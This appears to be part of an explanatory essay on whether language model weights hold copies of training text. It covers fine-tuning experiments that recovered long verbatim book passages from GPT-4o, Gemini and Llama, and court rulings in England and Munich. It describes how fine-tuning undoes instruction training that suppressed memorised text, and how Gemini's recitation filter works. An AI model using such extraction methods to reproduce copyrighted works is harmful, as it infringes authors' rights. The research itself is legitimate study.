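The estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* implies that no model can hold all its training text. The larger Apertus model's training text would take up over 400 times as much space as its weights.

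Models also never output most of that text. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, as OpenAI sold it, for passages from 81 copyrighted books, it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. A developer can fairly say that a model mostly learns what many documents have in common, and that a page that appeared once in training usually affects the model too little for anyone to recover it.

But a model too small to store all its training text may still store a lot of it. By the same estimate, the larger Apertus model could hold about 50,000 novels of 100,000 words each if it stored nothing else. OpenAI's point about strings of numbers fails, as Hamburg's argument about tokens does, because an ordinary text file is also made of numbers.

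### What "store" would have to mean

If storing a text means keeping a file that someone can open and read, no language model stores its training text. By that definition, a compressed archive doesn't store the novel inside it either, because no one can read the novel until the right program unpacks it.

A more useful question is how much of the text comes from the weights. If a user pastes a page into a chatbot and asks for it back, the text comes from the user. But if the user types only a title and the chatbot writes the page, nearly all of the text comes from the weights, because a title contains far too little information to determine 300 words. A definition of storing a copy must also exclude text that a model could produce without having trained on it, such as the numbers from one to a hundred.

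Unlike an archive, a chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, so it may not return the same text every time. Suppose one model gives each correct token in a 100-token passage a probability of 99%. It will write the whole passage in about 37% of attempts (0.99<sup>100</sup>). A second model that gives each correct token 90% will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. The first model plainly stores the passage in some sense, but it is less clear whether the second does.

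In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) say copyright law has not previously had to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work. They expect courts to find that it does only if the work is straightforward to extract. Both call this likely outcome unsatisfying as policy, although Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI developers in several copyright cases. Under such a rule, a new extraction method could turn a model into a copy without any change to its weights.

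### Books recovered from the weights

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 50 books on 17 models. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, some of the models had memorised entire books almost word for word. In 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and others extended such tests to commercial models whose weights are not public. Both teams gave the models some of a book's text to continue, so a sceptic could say that the prompt supplied part of the answer.

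Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books by 47 contemporary authors, without supplying any of the books' text. None of these books were in the fine-tuning data. The main measure, coverage, is the share of a book's words that appear in at least one matching run of five or more words, counted over 100 replies to each summary. The team excluded from the matches any wording that the summary contained.

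The table shows the five results with the most text in long runs, followed by averages. The averages in the last column are approximate.

| Book and model | Covered by runs of 5 or more words | Covered by runs of over 50 words |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 92% | 69% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79% | 44% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 86% | 44% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| *Sapiens*, GPT-4o | 68% | 24% |
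| Average after fine-tuning on other authors | 49% | 3% |
| Average after fine-tuning on the same author | 35% | 1% |
| Average for GPT-4o before fine-tuning | 7% | 0% |

Even a coverage of 49% doesn't mean that anyone could read half the book. In the tests on other authors, 77% of the covered words were in runs of only five to nine words. A model can match some of those runs by writing ordinary English about the same plot, although Liu and colleagues compared the books with unrelated texts and found that chance matches were much rarer than the matches in their results.

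The long runs are much stronger evidence. The longest exceeded 460 words. Even if a model not trained on the book had a 50% chance of guessing each word correctly, its chance of getting 460 in a row would be about 10<sup>−138</sup>. The models also often reproduced a passage other than the one summarized, so the summary can't have supplied the wording. This happened with 40% of GPT-4o's runs of over 20 words, and one passage of *Midnight's Children* came up in response to 23 different summaries.

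### Where the text came from

Fine-tuning might have taught the models the text, as it sometimes does in relearning experiments. To check, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested them on books by 32 other authors. The models still recited those books. The results were similar for five randomly chosen pairs of authors. Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *Coraline*, so the models must have learned it earlier.

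The team also tested the models on *The Handmaid's Tale* after two other kinds of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs, so practice in expanding summaries is not enough to bring the text back. Liu and colleagues think Woolf's novels worked because the models had already seen them in pretraining, and training on them again restored their access to other text from that stage. This is plausible, but the machine-written stories presumably also differ from literary novels in style, and one test book can't separate the two explanations.

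Meta published both the base model and the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights, which allowed a more direct comparison. Coverage in the base model reached 92%, with stretches of up to 2,680 words. In the instruction-following version it was between 10% and 25%. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami brought coverage back to between 50% and 80%, so Meta's instruction training had suppressed the books without removing them. Two French novels showed the same pattern, though the fine-tuning was entirely in English.

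How the books got into the training data is less certain. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the longest recited runs. About 90% of the runs of over 150 words had no exact match, which suggests that the models had trained on whole books, but only about 13% were missing when the search ignored capitals and punctuation. Eighty of the 81 books were in at least one of two well-known pirate collections. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is circumstantial, and none of the three developers has fully disclosed its training data.

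Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice that named the book it had been about to recite. Liu and colleagues infer that Google keeps copies of these books to check replies against. Google might instead check replies against digital fingerprints of the books, but either way it needs some record of them outside the model, and its 2023 statement about "the model itself" doesn't cover that record.

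These results don't apply equally to all training text. Liu and colleagues chose prize-winning and bestselling authors, among others, and models better memorised books that had more reader ratings. An obscure novel, or a web page that appeared once, is much less likely to be reproduced. The models are also older: Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o date from 2024, the other two from 2025. A developer making a statement about a newer model has to test that model.

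### An English ruling based on an agreed fact

The best-known judgment in the developers' favour is *Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others v. Stability AI Ltd*, which the English High Court decided on 4 November 2025. Getty owns a large archive of photographs, and Stability AI develops the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Wilkins (2025), Getty had trouble proving that the training took place in the UK and dropped its main copyright claim before the trial ended. It continued to claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

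Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But she held that it must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that the weights never had. She described them as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. She accepted that Getty's pictures had altered the weights (Wiggin, 2025), but in her view that did not make the weights a copy.

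The ruling is weak support for a developer's claim that models store nothing, because Getty conceded the point. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that both sides agreed that the weights store no visual information from the training images. Popple and Acton, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, likewise note that Getty never alleged that the model stored its pictures.

In the same case, some images from Stable Diffusion carried Getty's watermarks, and the judge found that a limited number of them infringed Getty's trade marks. The weights could evidently reproduce a mark that had appeared on a great many training images, though this doesn't show that they could reproduce any particular photograph.

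Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. It argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy, because the statute covers an article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. If the court agrees, Getty could win even though the weights store no copies. Popple and Acton note that such a ruling might affect only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, because the weights behind the web version stay on servers abroad. They expect a decision one to two months after the hearing. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* also cautions against expecting too much from the appeal, which will leave the question of storage to another case.

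### Two Munich rulings based on recited works

A week after the High Court's ruling, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite result in a case against OpenAI. GEMA, which manages rights for composers and lyricists, had sued over nine German song lyrics. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and custom chatbots based on GPT-4o for the lyrics, using plain questions such as "What is the chorus of [song title]?" The custom chatbots had web search switched off and instructions that described them as experts who could recite any song in full. The replies contained the lyrics, sometimes with changes.

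The court compared the replies with the original lyrics and concluded that the models had memorised the songs. As PwC's *LG München* explains, the court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be chance. Under the legal test it then applied, the lyrics had to be physically fixed in the model, and people had to be able to perceive them, if only with the help of a device. The court found that the weights met the first condition, even though nobody could point to a separate block of data for each song, and that the chatbot met the second.

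The Munich Regional Court rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same reply, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025). The court also held that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covers assembling the training data but not the copies that end up in the model.

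The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and, separately, to stop reproducing them in its chatbot's replies, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. A filter could satisfy only the second order. To comply with the first, OpenAI would presumably have to retrain without the lyrics, stop running the affected models in Germany, get a licence, or find an unlearning method that actually removes the lyrics. The judgment was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

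On 31 July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, a US company whose system generates songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the original lyrics of six works, each with a title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but no melody. They entered the same prompt 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" (LG München I, 2026). The system produced two recordings each time, and GEMA chose the clearest match for each work.

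The court again inferred memorisation from the outputs. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail and still count as copies. Suno kept the model on servers in Germany, so the court found that the copying took place there. But it rejected one of GEMA's claims, which required people to be able to call up the song whenever they chose. The court found that a system needing as many attempts as the 176 prompts doesn't allow this.

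I find the evidence against Suno less convincing than the evidence against OpenAI. The prompts contained the songs' lyrics, which partly determine the rhythm, and GEMA could pick the best of up to 352 recordings. It would help to know how often a generator that had never trained on "Atemlos" produces something as close. The court did its own musical comparison and refused Suno's requests for expert evidence. Chance is a less likely explanation for the works that needed only a few prompts.

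### How far the rulings really disagree

| | *Getty v Stability AI* | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Image generator | Chatbot | Music generator |
| Evidence of works in the weights | None; Getty accepted there were no copies | Nine lyrics, in reply to plain questions | Six works, after 4–176 identical prompts each |
| Do the weights contain a copy? | No | Yes | Yes |

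The difference in evidence explains most of the split between the English and German judgments, though PPC Land describes them as two readings of the same technical question. The High Court also treated a model that contains a copy as a possible infringing copy. Liu and colleagues argue that the court might well have ruled for Getty if Getty had shown that the weights retained its pictures. The models also differ, so a finding about one can't settle what another has memorised. The Munich court wrote in the Suno judgment that "Not all models memorize their training data."

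Some legal disagreement may remain about when a model's weights count as a copy. The Munich court counts probabilities in the weights as a copy if they lead to recognisable output. No English court has yet had to decide the point, and American courts haven't ruled on it either, although Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI. US judges have rejected the simpler argument that a model infringes copyright merely because it trained on protected works.

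In 2025 two US courts found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, partly because there was no evidence that the models' outputs reproduced them. Liu and colleagues argue that their results on memorisation could weaken that defence, since readers might get the text from a model instead of buying the book. Few readers will fine-tune a model to read *Twilight*, so the lost sales may be small. A more likely problem is that a company fine-tunes a model as a writing assistant and unknowingly publishes someone else's sentences.

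### The case before the EU's highest court

The Munich court thought the law was clear in the OpenAI case, so it didn't ask the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. It pointed to a Hungarian case already pending there, *Like Company v Google*, in which a publisher complains about the use of its news articles by Google's Gemini chatbot. That case may not settle the matter, because on 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice, recommended that it decline to answer the two questions about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and the publisher's right covers "online use" of them, which doesn't include training.

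Szpunar's (2026) advice in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* mostly concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering a question. A chatbot can repeat such an article even if its weights hold none of it, because the article reaches the model through its input. Szpunar also discusses training in case the court wants to address it, and he thinks it involves reproducing protected works. But he warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. The judges don't have to follow his advice. If they do, national courts will still decide for themselves whether weights can be copies.

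### A sentence a developer could defend

OpenAI's statement from 2023 is true if "store copies" means keeping files. Most readers will take it to mean that the text is no longer there to be recovered, and for parts of some well-known books that was false of the models Liu and colleagues tested. "Our model stores its training text" would be misleading too, because nobody could recover most of it. Nor can a developer promise a complete list of what its model has memorised, since a failed extraction doesn't prove that a passage is absent. For a large language model that has shown memorisation in tests, its developer could defend this sentence today:

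"The weights contain no files of our training text, but they encode some passages well enough for the model to reproduce them word for word. Our filters and later training make this less likely without reliably removing those passages."
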